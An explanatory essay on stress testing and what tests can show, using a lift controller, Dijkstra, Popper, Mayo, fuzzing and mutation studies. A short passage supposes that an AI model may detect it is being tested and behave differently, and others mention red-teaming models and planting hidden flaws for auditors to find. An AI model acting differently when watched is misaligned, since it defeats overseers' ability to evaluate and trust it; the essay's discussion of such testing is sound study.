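# Stress-testing systems as a route to understanding complex technology

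## Testing a system whose inside is unknown

A stress test is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, through load, odd inputs, damage or attack, to see whether and how it breaks. Aircraft engineers bend wings until they snap, cryptographers attack each other's ciphers, and AI companies pay outsiders to coax forbidden answers out of their models. In each case, people test the system because they have to decide whether to rely on it without fully knowing how it works. The design may be a trade secret, or public but too large for any one person to follow. An AI model is even harder to understand, because training produced its inner workings and nobody wrote them down.

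Software standards often define stress testing more narrowly. The ISO definition in imbus' glossary entry *stress testing* covers only loads at or beyond the specified limits and shortages of resources such as memory. The broad sense also includes sabotage and attack.

A black-box test uses only what goes into a system and what comes out. A tester with white-box access can also look inside, at the code, the design, the internal signals or, in an AI model, the weights (the numbers set during training). In an example from KV, a columnist for *Communications of the ACM*, white-box reviewers get a phone plus its code and design documents, while black-box reviewers get only the phone. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* also describes a "gray-box" tester, who starts with partial information, such as an ordinary user's account.

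Most of the definitions here use an invented example, the lift in a ten-storey office building. Its controller is in a sealed metal box. Wires run into the box from the call buttons, the door and position sensors, a load sensor under the car floor and a card reader that controls access to the top floor. Other wires run out to the motor, the brake and the doors. The manufacturer will not release the code, and the building manager has to decide whether to let people ride.

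### Faults, failures and the oracle

Suppose the program keeps a list of pending requests with room for sixteen, and the programmer forgot to check for a seventeenth. When one arrives, it overwrites the neighbouring piece of memory, which records whether the doors are shut. The car may then move with its doors open.

The missing check is a fault, a defect in the system. The car moving with open doors is a failure, the wrong behaviour that someone sees when something triggers the fault. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) put an error between the two, defined as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. In the lift, the error is the false door record. Many errors never cause a failure. If the door sensor refreshes the record a tenth of a second later, the car stays put, and a black-box tester who has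 just triggered a dangerous fault sees nothing wrong.

The fault lies dormant until the seventeenth request comes. According to Avizienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large programs are elusive. They are triggered only by a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, and testers struggle to reproduce them. Testers can rarely try every combination. The lift has 18 call buttons on the landings and 10 in the car, so there are 2^28, or about 268 million, possible sets of pending requests. Testing one set a second would take about eight and a half years, even without varying the timing, the load or the position of the car.

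Testers also need an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. A simple one is the rule that the car never moves with its doors open. It is much harder to judge whether the lift was right to pass the sixth floor while somebody was waiting there. For that, the tester needs the manufacturer's specification, a reference unit known to be good, or a second controller built by another team to the same specification and run alongside the first. The specification itself can also be wrong. If it doesn't say that the doors must stay shut at a burning floor, a controller that opens them there complies with it, but Avizienis and colleagues still count this as a failure.

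### Four ways to break a lift

The plainest method is overload. The tester presses all 28 buttons at once, puts too much weight in the car and runs it nonstop for a week. She must know the rated limits beforehand to tell when she has exceeded them. She must also decide what counts as breaking, since nobody expects normal service from an overfull lift. IEEE's *Stress Test* gives a workable rule that software should degrade gracefully under excess load and recover when the load drops. By that rule, the lift may make passengers wait, or sound a buzzer and refuse to move, but it must not move with its doors open. Pressing all 28 buttons would probably make this lift do that within the first minute.

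Overloading hardware can also speed up its aging. A component that runs 50 °C above its rated temperature may age by years in a few hundred hours, and engineers can estimate how many using the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to the speed of chemical reactions. No comparable equation converts an hour of rapid button presses into years of ordinary use.

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs to make it fail. The early tool Fuzz did this to Unix programs with random strings (Micskei, Majzik and Tam, 2006). For the lift, the tester puts random signals on the input wires, and she needs to know only which wires there are and roughly what they carry. The oracle is crude because nobody has worked out the right response to each random input. The usual criterion is that the program must not crash or freeze, so a controller that delivers everybody to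 the wrong floor would pass.

In fault injection, the tester deliberately breaks a part to see how the rest of the system responds. She might cut the wire to a lift's door sensor, let the supply voltage sag, or flip a bit in the controller's memory. This takes more prior knowledge of the lift's parts and of which breakdowns the designers meant it to survive. Flipping a chosen bit also requires white-box access. The lift fails the test only if the damage spreads beyond the part she broke. If the door sensor is dead, for example, the car should stop and remain stopped.

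Another way to test a system is to attack it. A red team is a group of people or programs asked to attack a system on its owner's behalf. Under the definition in the glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards agency, they emulate what a potential adversary could do. A penetration test is narrower, and its aim is to get round a system's security features. KV treats it as a black-box test, but usage varies. Under one of the definitions in NIST's entry *penetration testing*, the testers get all available documentation, including source code.

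An attacker needs a goal, such as reaching the top floor without a card, and the lift's security has failed if the attacker gets there, even if every component worked as designed. If a firefighters' key switch overrides the card reader and copies of the key are easy to buy, a maintenance engineer would find nothing to repair. Real lifts have weaknesses of this sort. DEF CON's *Elevators 101*, a talk at a hacker conference, covered using special operating modes to reach restricted areas, and DEF CON's *Elevator Hacking* (2014) compared a lift to an unlocked staircase in terms of building security.

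### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The manager who orders such tests may want to find faults to repair, estimate how safe the lift is, or understand how it works. A test that serves one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

A tester looking for faults to repair should test whatever is most likely to break, and it hardly matters how often a passenger would meet the same conditions. Avizienis and colleagues call this fault removal. They include retesting after each correction, because a repair can introduce new faults.

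Estimating how safe a lift is, called fault forecasting, requires test inputs like those passengers will produce, in about the same proportions. A tester who finds and fixes thirty faults in a week has helped the manager but has not told her whether the lift is safe. Those thirty may be nearly all the faults there were, or just the easiest to find out of three hundred. The repairs also changed the program, so the rides logged before them were, strictly, tests of a different version.

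Someone who wants to understand the controller will look for patterns in how it fails and care less about whether it passes. Sixteen requests cause no trouble but seventeen do, whichever floors they come from, which suggests that the controller keeps requests in a list of fixed size. She can test this guess, for instance by checking whether seventeen requests cause trouble even in an empty car standing still. The guess could still be wrong, because the limit might lie in the wiring between the buttons and the controller, and the two can look alike from outside. Companies that practice chaos engineering, which means deliberately switching off parts of their own running services, do so partly to understand them in this way.

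### Chance, abnormal conditions and opponents

Testers also differ in where they get their test conditions. In reliability testing, the conditions arise by chance, much as they do in service. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions of use. Krishnan (2003), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, defines it as the probability that the system survives the whole interval from 0 to t, or R(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time of the first failure.

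Suppose the lift's car always moves with its doors open when seventeen requests pile up, and that in ordinary use this happens at random about once in ten years. If nothing else can go wrong, the lift's reliability over one month is e^(−1/120), or about 0.99, so a month of ordinary riding would miss the fault 99 times in 100. It would also give a fair picture of what passengers will experience in an average month, provided the test rides follow the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions the lift meets in real use.

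Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when inputs or conditions are abnormal or hostile. Robustness testers look for such inputs and conditions, however rare. The definition has changed little in decades. *A Systematic Review on Software Robustness Assessment* (Laranjeiro, Agnelo and Bernardino, 2021) still refers to correct operation under "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", which is close to the wording of a 1990 IEEE glossary.

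The term "robustness testing" is often traced to Ballista, a project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening*, the project was named after an ancient catapult-like weapon because the researchers bombarded operating systems with conflicting inputs until the systems crashed. The term is probably a little older, since DO-178B, a 1992 aviation software standard, already dealt with robustness tests. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) reports that some readers mistook these for an optional addition to the tests that the requirements called for. Ballista added a way to automate such tests with hardly any knowledge of the software.

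*Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes a way to test an operating system without knowing how it works inside. An operating system offers programs a set of functions, such as "read", which takes a file, a place in memory and a length. The researchers prepared a short list of values for each type of input, some ordinary and some absurd, and tried every combination, which for "read" meant 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. A test passed if nothing crashed or hung. The ordinary values mattered as much as the absurd ones. On several systems, the function "write" returned normally whenever the length was zero, whatever the other inputs were, so an invalid memory address caused a crash only when the length was sensible.

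Researchers tested up to 233 functions on each of ten commercial and free operating systems. On each system, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test. The average failure rate per function ranged from 10% on IBM's AIX to 23% on QNX, and on three of the systems a single function could crash the whole machine.

Kropp and colleagues warn that their failure rates assume every test value is equally likely, which is far from true of any real program, and that they never aimed to predict failures in normal operation. The 23% therefore does not mean that nearly a quarter of calls will fail in service. The tests were good at finding faults of omission. *Mutation Testing* (2016), a blog post that presents Ballista as its author's earlier work, notes that robustness tests reveal where necessary code is missing. The lift has this defect, and a white-box tester could run every line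 of its program without finding it, because the check that would have prevented the failure was never written.

Whether an input is abnormal depends on where the system is used. Kropp and colleagues cite the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501, caused partly by navigation software reused from Ariane 4 that could not handle the new rocket's different flight conditions. Lanigan, Guttendorf and colleagues later applied robustness testing to robots and other autonomous systems, where unexpected inputs can endanger bystanders.

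Security testing must also account for an opponent who chooses the conditions. Someone who knows about the pile-up of requests that occurs by chance once a decade can cause it whenever they like by pressing seventeen buttons, so the once-a-decade rate is no guide to the danger. Avizienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that there was no accepted probability theory for security against deliberate faults, and that evaluators relied partly on judging how carefully the developers had worked.

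### Where the views part

People who rely on such tests disagree about how much they can learn from them. The most sceptical hold that tests can reveal faults but never show that none are left. Others reply that surviving a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed any fault present, is real evidence in a system's favour. Reliability statisticians want to quantify what a record of testing shows, and accept that any practicable amount of testing can support only a limited claim. A fourth group cares less about whether a system passes than about learning how it works by breaking it. A fifth holds that only knowledge of the inside can settle whether faults remain.

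Much of the disagreement is about whether a test resembles real use, what skilled attackers' failure to break a system shows, and what a tester can conclude about a system that behaves differently under test. A system may do this because an engineer programmed it to or, in the case of an AI model, because it can detect that it is being tested.

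## The view that tests can only reveal faults

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of the sceptical view in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that program testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". People usually quote this sentence alone, but in the original it is a corollary of an argument about a black box.

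### Dijkstra's multiplier

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anybody could know that the circuit was correct. Testing every pair of numbers would have taken more than 10,000 years, because there are 2^54 pairs, or about 18 quadrillion, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds. In a second essay, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed a slower rate of 2^14 multiplications a second and arrived at 30,000 years.

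At a billion tests a second, modern hardware could try every pair of inputs to the 27-bit multiplier in about seven months. But circuits have also grown. Two 32-bit inputs give 2^64 pairs, which would take about 585 years at the same speed. A million machines working in parallel could finish in about five hours, but for two 64-bit inputs they would need about ten million billion years, because doubling the width of the inputs squares the number of cases.

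A multiplier is also an easy case because it has no memory. A lift controller's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened since someone switched it on. With 28 buttons there are about 9 × 10^28 possible sequences of twenty presses, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly three trillion years. The number of routes through a program grows in a similar way, since each yes-or-no decision can double it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, call this the "path-complexity catastrophe", a term they take from Symons and Horner.

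Some systems are small enough to test completely. A safety interlock with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 cases, and a tester can try them all in a morning. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point against the dictum that testing can never show the absence of bugs, since trying every input of a function with finitely many inputs amounts to a proof. "Never" is therefore too strong, though it is close enough for most systems that people worry about.

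Dijkstra argued that the multiplier had to be right for every input, even though in its whole working life it would perform practically none of the multiplications it was capable of, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A programmer who writes "price times quantity" deliberately ignores the particular numbers, and may do so only if the circuit is right for all of them.

Since testers cannot try everything, they take a sample, and their chance of finding a fault depends on how common it is. If the circuit gets one pair in a million wrong, random testing at a billion pairs a second finds about a thousand wrong answers every second. If it gets only one pair out of 2^64 wrong, a year of such testing has about one chance in 585 of finding it. Dijkstra particularly worried that the wrong answers might be concentrated in whole classes of "critical" cases that the sample missed.

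The difficulty grows with the size of the program. Dijkstra reckoned that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. For 10,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that comes to about one in 22,000. Each component of a large program therefore needs a much higher probability of being correct than it would need on its own.

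He concluded that people should stop treating the mechanism as a black box. By studying its structure, they might show that if certain cases work then all the others must, and so reduce the number of tests needed, perhaps to zero. More black-box testing would not be enough, which is why *On the reliability of programs* rejects a proposal to generate test cases automatically. The dictum is therefore about black-box tests, and it applies much less to tests chosen by someone who knows the mechanism's structure.

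### Popper's swans

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar argument about science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. Seeing any number of white swans does not prove that all swans are white, but seeing one black swan disproves it. The claim that a program is correct has the same form, because it means that the output is right for every input. One wrong output therefore disproves the claim, while right outputs prove it only if they cover every possible input.

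Popper was concerned with laws of nature, which cover an unlimited number of instances, so no amount of observation could verify them. But the multiplier has finitely many inputs, and only a lack of time and money prevents a complete check. Popper accepted that surviving hard tests "corroborates" a theory, though he denied that this makes it probable.

### Why a pass says little about the next input

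Bridge builders cannot test every load either, but testing a sample of loads works well for them. If a bridge carries 40 tonnes without trouble, it will almost certainly carry 39. This inference relies on continuity, meaning that a small change in the load produces a small change in how the bridge responds. Physical structures have exceptions, such as resonance, but engineers know roughly where to look for them.

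David Parnas, John van Schouwen and Shu Po Kwan argued in *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software* (1990) that software testers, unlike bridge engineers, cannot infer what happens between their test points. A program's decisions depend on individual bits, so changing one bit can send it into an entirely different part of its code.

Ordinary Unix programs provide many examples. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) traces one crash to a bracket counter in flex, a tool for writing compilers. Flex adds one to the counter at each opening bracket and subtracts one at each closing bracket. The counter cannot hold negative numbers, so if the input has one closing bracket too many, the count jumps from zero to the largest number the variable can store. Test files with balanced brackets would not reveal this, however many were run. The programmer had written a check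 against it, but the check compiled to nothing on the platform where the crash occurred.

The typesetting program pdftex uses a number to record where its output should go. A value of 17 means the screen, 16 means nowhere, and 0 to 15 each mean a numbered file. To turn off its output, the program subtracts one from 17. Random input led it to subtract one again, which gave 15, and it crashed because file 15 was not open. Another program, bison, hung on a file that contained only a single carriage return.

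Testers can deal with such jumps if they know where the boundaries are, by trying the values on either side. A tester who knew that the lift's list holds sixteen requests would try seventeen and see it fail at once, whereas a black-box tester has to guess the limit.

### Easy questions, asked again

A current AI model that passes a test may fail even the same input on the next try, because models usually pick their words partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that researchers at Google built to measure this inconsistency. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put them to 18 models.

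The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure, which credits a model if it is right at least once in several tries. They averaged 85.8% on a strict measure, which requires a model to be right on every repeated try and variant. The gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least consistent. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

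Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The strict score also combines repeats with variants, so by itself it cannot distinguish inconsistent answers to the same question from errors caused by a change of wording. In either case, one correct answer was weak evidence that the next would be correct.

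Kelly and colleagues built families only from seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% does not estimate how often the best models get easy questions right in general. They looked for faults and found them, as the dictum leads one to expect of a test.

Spelda and Stritecky apply the same reasoning to red-teaming. A company may ask its model a hundred thousand dangerous questions and get a proper refusal each time. To predict from this how the model will behave in all future cases, the company must assume something about how the remaining errors are spread over the possible questions. Nobody knows this, because finding out would require testing every possible question, which is impossible. Spelda and Stritecky accept that the company can still make the prediction, but they deny that it is a guarantee.

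### What random characters found in Unix

The first half of Dijkstra's dictum praises testing. He wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing can show the presence of bugs "very effectively", and the history of fuzzing supports this claim.

During a thunderstorm, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was connected to his office computer over a telephone line, and the rain was adding stray characters to whatever he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed so many standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up with an experiment, described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote Fuzz, which generated random characters, and a second tool that passed the characters to programs expecting a person at a keyboard. They then tested 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on versions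 of Unix from several makers. They used inputs of 1,000 to 100,000 characters, with and without unprintable ones.

Only crashes and hangs counted as failures, yet between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed on each of the six systems that got the full set of tests. IBM's AIX had the lowest failure rate. It was a commercial product that IBM had already tested, so Miller and colleagues took its failures as a sign that random input finds errors that conventional tests miss.

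They made no claim about what was left. They wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in any given program.

Later rounds justified the caution. By 1995, as Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995), in *Fuzz Revisited*, reported, the systems they had tested before had become noticeably more reliable, but still failed at significant rates. In 2018 the security company Trail of Bits, in *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), turned the original tools on a modern version of Ubuntu Linux and found bugs again. Miller's group repeated the study in 2020, with these results beside the earlier ones:

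| Year of tests | System | Utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Six versions of Unix | 24.5% to 33.3% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 2006 | macOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% (9 of 74) |
| 2020 | macOS | 16% (12 of 76) |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% (15 of 78) |

The rise in failures since 1995 and 2006 does not prove that the software got worse, because the 2020 tests used larger inputs. These ran to 100 million characters, a thousand times the earlier maximum, and nine of the utilities failed only on inputs larger than any in the earlier studies. Passing the earlier tests therefore did not show that a utility was free of faults. Some of the bugs had been in the code since 1994, even though fuzzing became a standard technique in the decades that followed. Five utilities that had failed in earlier rounds failed again in 2020, each for a different reason than before.

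### Failures can mislead too

Failed tests can be inconclusive too, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906. An experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the tester cannot deduce which from the failure alone. For example, if a tester records a lift moving with its doors open, the controller may be faulty, or she may have wired her own door sensor backwards.

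In 2020, Miller's group repeatedly ran into test results that could be mistaken for faults in the program under test. They counted a program as hung if it was still running after 300 seconds, but one calculator that passed this limit finished correctly after six hours. A text-indexing program written in Rust had processed 22% of its input after 34 hours, and the researchers counted it as hung while admitting that technically it was not. On a Mac, the gcc command starts a different compiler, clang, so a careless tester would have blamed the wrong program. Stray control characters in the random input could kill a program that had nothing wrong with it. The test rig itself had an obscure bug, which the researchers needed outside help to find.

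Even a real failure may mislead testers about where the fault is. Rushby (1994) notes in *Critical System Properties* that the fault may have done its damage many internal states before the system visibly misbehaves.

The sceptic can accept all this and still keep most of the asymmetry. Doubts about a particular failure are limited in number, and a tester can work through them. She can run the same input again, swap the sensor, or try another machine. Miller and colleagues got the source code of every utility that failed and traced the cause, often to a single line. After that there is little left to interpret. No comparable procedure turns a pile of passes into the absence of faults. (It does need the source code, so a black-box tester has to settle for less.)

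A bad oracle also makes passes less reliable than failures, because somebody eventually investigates a false alarm, while a false pass goes unnoticed. Any of the Unix utilities that survived the fuzzing could have been producing nonsense, and the experiment would still have recorded a success.

Dijkstra thought proofs were open to this kind of doubt too. The blogger egdaylight quotes him as saying that nobody can guarantee a proof is correct, since one would have to prove that the proof was flawless, and so on without end.

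### Software that works without proof

A more damaging objection is that large programs are mostly not disasters, even though hardly anybody proves programs correct. If tests cannot show that a program is free of faults, we should expect large programs to be disasters. Cook (2018) recalls in *Software quality* that many people in the 1980s believed programs could not grow much bigger without formal proof. Programs kept growing, and proof did not catch on.

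Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, had helped invent methods for proving programs correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he surveyed industrial practice and found much the same methods as in other branches of engineering. Companies reviewed designs strictly, ran a wide range of targeted tests, and kept removing errors from products already in use. They also over-engineered, for instance by adding checks for conditions that should never arise. Proof played only a small direct part, though Hoare credited the theory behind it with guiding good practice.

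According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, professionally written code contains between one and ten errors per thousand lines. A system of ten million lines would then contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors, any of which could in principle be disastrous. Yet software errors accounted for only ten of the several thousand deaths that people had attributed to dependence on computers.

This is consistent with the dictum, since Hoare's programs were full of bugs, as we would expect from Dijkstra's p^N. But it contradicts a further claim in *On the reliability of programs*, that once programmers lose their intellectual grip on a program, they will never make it reliable. People do rely on such programs, because most of the remaining errors are in parts that users seldom reach. Dijkstra was right that tests cannot establish correctness, but wrong to think that only correctness would suffice. For many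 purposes rare failures are acceptable, and statisticians can use test results to bound how often they occur.

Hoare later went further, calling it his "basic mistake" to have set proof up in opposition to testing, when each supports the other (quoted in Sutter, 2009, *Hoare on Testing*). He had also come to think that tests work by testing the programmer more than the program. Programmers whose code keeps failing learn to write more carefully or leave for another job, which also improves the code that no test touches. If so, counting the inputs tried underestimates what testing achieves.

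Software's good record is also partly due to the people who operate it. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) criticizes Hoare's paper for mentioning operators only as a source of error, although they keep such systems running. A program that fails once a month may look reliable from outside because somebody restarts it each time.

Fixing errors after release is a sensible policy for a word processor but a poor one for the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, where the first failure in service may do serious harm. The policy also works less well against attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary users never produce. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, computer scientist John Regehr describes a software industry stuck with releasing products and patching them afterwards, while a market grows in ways to exploit the errors. In 1988,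 the year of the first fuzzing experiments, a worm spread across the early internet partly through a program that read its input without checking the length. Miller and colleagues found the same mistake behind one of the crashes caused by their random characters.

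## The view that surviving a severe test is evidence

Tests can't prove that a lift is faultless, but its manager still has to decide whether to open it. She would be right to trust a lift that had survived a month of deliberate attempts to make it fail more than one that its maker had tested only by pressing a few buttons. Popper, and later the American philosopher Deborah Mayo, tried to explain why.

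### Corroboration

In *Corroboration, or how a theory stands up to tests*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that how strongly tests corroborate a theory depends more on how severe they are than on how many there are. He judged "all crows are black" to be less well corroborated than Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, even though far more observations supported the claim about crows.

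In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper recalled two examples from 1919, one of a feeble test and one of a severe test. He had told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that the theory could accommodate any behaviour, so its thousand successes counted for very little. Einstein's theory of gravitation, however, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Nobody would have expected this before Einstein, and photographs showing the stars in their usual positions would have refuted his theory.

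Claims about machines differ in the same way. "The lift copes well with heavy use" is compatible with almost anything that happens in a test. A hard test could disprove the claim "The lift never moves with its doors open, whichever buttons people press" in the first minute, so surviving that test is much stronger evidence for it.

Popper also required that the tester sincerely try to refute the theory. Sincerity isn't enough, though, because a tester can spend all week trying to make a lift fail and still miss an open door if her own door sensor is stuck on "shut". Mayo (2006) objected that Popper couldn't show that a test was severe because he had confined himself to deductive logic.

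### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, keeps Popper's term but defines it by a probability. A claim C passes a test T severely, with result x, if

- x agrees with C, and
- T would very probably have given a result that agreed less well with C than x does, if C were false.

The severity is the probability in the second condition:

SEV(T, x, C) = P(a result that agrees less well with C than x does; C is false)

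C is the claim the tester wants to conclude, for instance that the controller has no fault of a certain kind. T is the whole procedure, including how she picked the inputs, what oracle she used, when she stopped and which results she reported. The result x is what she saw. If the test can only be passed or failed, the severity of a pass is the probability that the test would have caught the fault if it had been there. This probability describes how the procedure would perform over many repetitions, not a degree of belief in C. The formula marks the difference by using a semicolon where a Bayesian would put a vertical bar.

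In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo distinguishes weak and strong forms of the severity requirement. Under the weak form, passing a test is no evidence if the test had little or no ability to find flaws, a situation she calls "bad evidence, no test". Dijkstra could have agreed with this form. Under the strong form, passing is positive evidence if the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found none.

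Whether that contradicts Dijkstra depends on the claim, because the same test can be severe for one claim and weak for another. Suppose a tester tries a billion random pairs of numbers on a 32-bit multiplier and every answer is right. The claim that fewer than one pair in a million gives a wrong answer has passed a very severe test, since a circuit with a higher error rate would almost certainly have given about a thousand wrong answers or more. The claim that no pair gives a wrong answer has hardly been tested, because if only one pair were bad, the sample would have had about one chance in 18 billion of including it.

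*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) notes that Mayo gives no general way to calculate the probability of a result if the claim is false. This is a serious difficulty because "the controller has a fault" covers millions of different faults, some obvious and some nearly undetectable, and a test has a different chance of catching each. The usual response is to narrow the claim to a kind of fault for which the test's detection rate can be measured.

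### Eighteen faults out of twenty

An engineer can measure how severe a test is by planting faults. Suppose she puts 20 faults into copies of a lift's program, and testers who don't know where they are find 18. The same testers then examine the real program just as thoroughly and find nothing. If the real program had a fault as easy to find as the planted ones, the testers would have had about a 90% chance of finding it.

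A Bayesian would also ask how probable a fault is after the test. Suppose the program had a 50% chance of containing one fault and was otherwise free of faults, and that the testers had a 10% chance of missing a fault and never raise false alarms. The chance that the fault exists and they missed it is 50% × 10% = 5%, and the chance that there was nothing to find is 50%. The probability of a fault, given that they found nothing, is therefore 5/55, or about 9%.

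The chance of a fault after a clean result depends heavily on the prior probability. A prior of 90% leaves a 47% chance of a fault, and a prior of 5% leaves about half a percent. The detection rate is also uncertain, because 18 out of 20 comes from a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, and at the bottom of that range the 9% chance of a fault rises to 24%.

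Mayo would report the 90% and leave out the prior. Either this program has the fault or it doesn't, and she sees no sound way to turn a guess, or a statistic about other programs, into a probability for this one. In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), she discusses a student, Isaac, who gets a test score that only 5% of unprepared students would reach. If he comes from a town where one student in a thousand is ready for college, Bayes' theorem gives only about a 2% probability that he is ready. A student with the same score from a town where more students are ready would count as ready. Mayo objects that this method treats a fact about the town as a fact about Isaac, and that under it no possible test result could count as good evidence that he is ready.

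Readers objected in the comments. One, Corey, pointed out that buyers of medical tests do care how common the disease is, because that determines how many positive results will be right. Mayo and Morey reply in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests* that such rates are irrelevant to evaluating a statistical test and distract from the evidence.

For the lift, both sides are partly right, because the tester and the manager have different jobs. The tester can measure a detection rate and defend it to anyone. The manager has to decide whether people may ride, and if nine of this manufacturer's last ten controllers turned out to be faulty, she would be foolish to ignore that. She can combine the tester's 90% with her own estimate of how likely a fault is, provided the tester hasn't included a different estimate in the reported result. Mayo herself says that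 people can pursue well-tested claims and probable claims for different purposes.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting faults in a program to estimate how many real ones remain. The method works like counting fish by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If testers find 18 of 20 planted faults and 36 real ones, the program probably had about 40 real ones to begin with, so about four are left.

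Mutation testing automates the planting of faults. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to". The tool runs the existing tests on every mutant and counts how many mutants make at least one test fail. In the lift, a mutant might accept a seventeenth request where the correct program stops at sixteen. If all the tests still pass, none of them checks that limit. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and somebody has to remove them before the count means much. The method requires the source code, so a black-box tester can't use it on a sealed controller.

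Laboratories use a simpler check called a positive control, which is a sample known to have the property they are looking for. When a laboratory tests swabs for a virus, it includes one that certainly contains the virus, and if that one comes out negative, it throws away the whole batch of results. In her 2018 book, Mayo gives the example of three scales that all show she has gained about four pounds on a trip. Each also registers three extra pounds when she holds three copies of a one-pound book, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all went wrong only when the weight was unknown. AI researchers do something similar when they train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether auditors can find it.

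All these methods assume that whatever finds the artificial fault would also find a real one. The evidence is mixed. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche compared artificial and real faults, using a European Space Agency program whose real faults were on record. Tests caught mutants about as often as real faults, but faults planted by hand in other programs seemed harder to catch. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real fault also caught mutants that earlier tests had missed. For 17%, no kind of mutant they considered could have stood in for the real fault.

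A later study by Mike Papadakis and colleagues, *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), was less encouraging. When they compared only test sets of the same size, the share of mutants a set caught was a weak guide to whether it would catch a real fault. Larger sets catch more mutants and more real faults, which had made the connection look stronger than it was.

The strongest evidence against using planted faults to evaluate tests comes from fuzzing. For *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Joshua Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 known real ones in the same collection. Most of the real bugs were far from the code that the fuzzers reached easily. Anyone who judged those fuzzers by the planted bugs would have badly overestimated how strong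 a clean result was as evidence that a program had no bugs.

Planted faults are therefore good at exposing a weak test. If testers miss half of them, a clean result on the real system is only weak evidence that it has no faults. A high score is harder to interpret, because it is a guide to how well testers find real faults only to the extent that somebody has compared detection of planted and real faults for that kind of system and test. If the testers' true chance of finding a real fault in the lift were 45% instead of 90%, their clean result would lower the probability of a fault from 50% to only about 35%.

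### Breaking wings

Aircraft engineers seldom need to plant faults, because they can raise the load until the wing breaks and see how much strength it had to spare. Regulators define the limit load as the largest load an aircraft should meet in service. According to Sieker (2012), in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, all large airliners must be designed for manoeuvre loads of 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps retracted. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and hold for a few seconds at the ultimate load, which is usually 1.5 times the limit load.

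Boeing tested the wings of its 777 on 14 January 1995. Over two and a half hours, jacks bent each wing upwards by about 25 feet, or 7.6 metres. Aviation Week reported that the wings snapped under a load of 500,000 pounds, about as Boeing had forecast. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the breaking point as 154% of the limit load, just above the required 150%.

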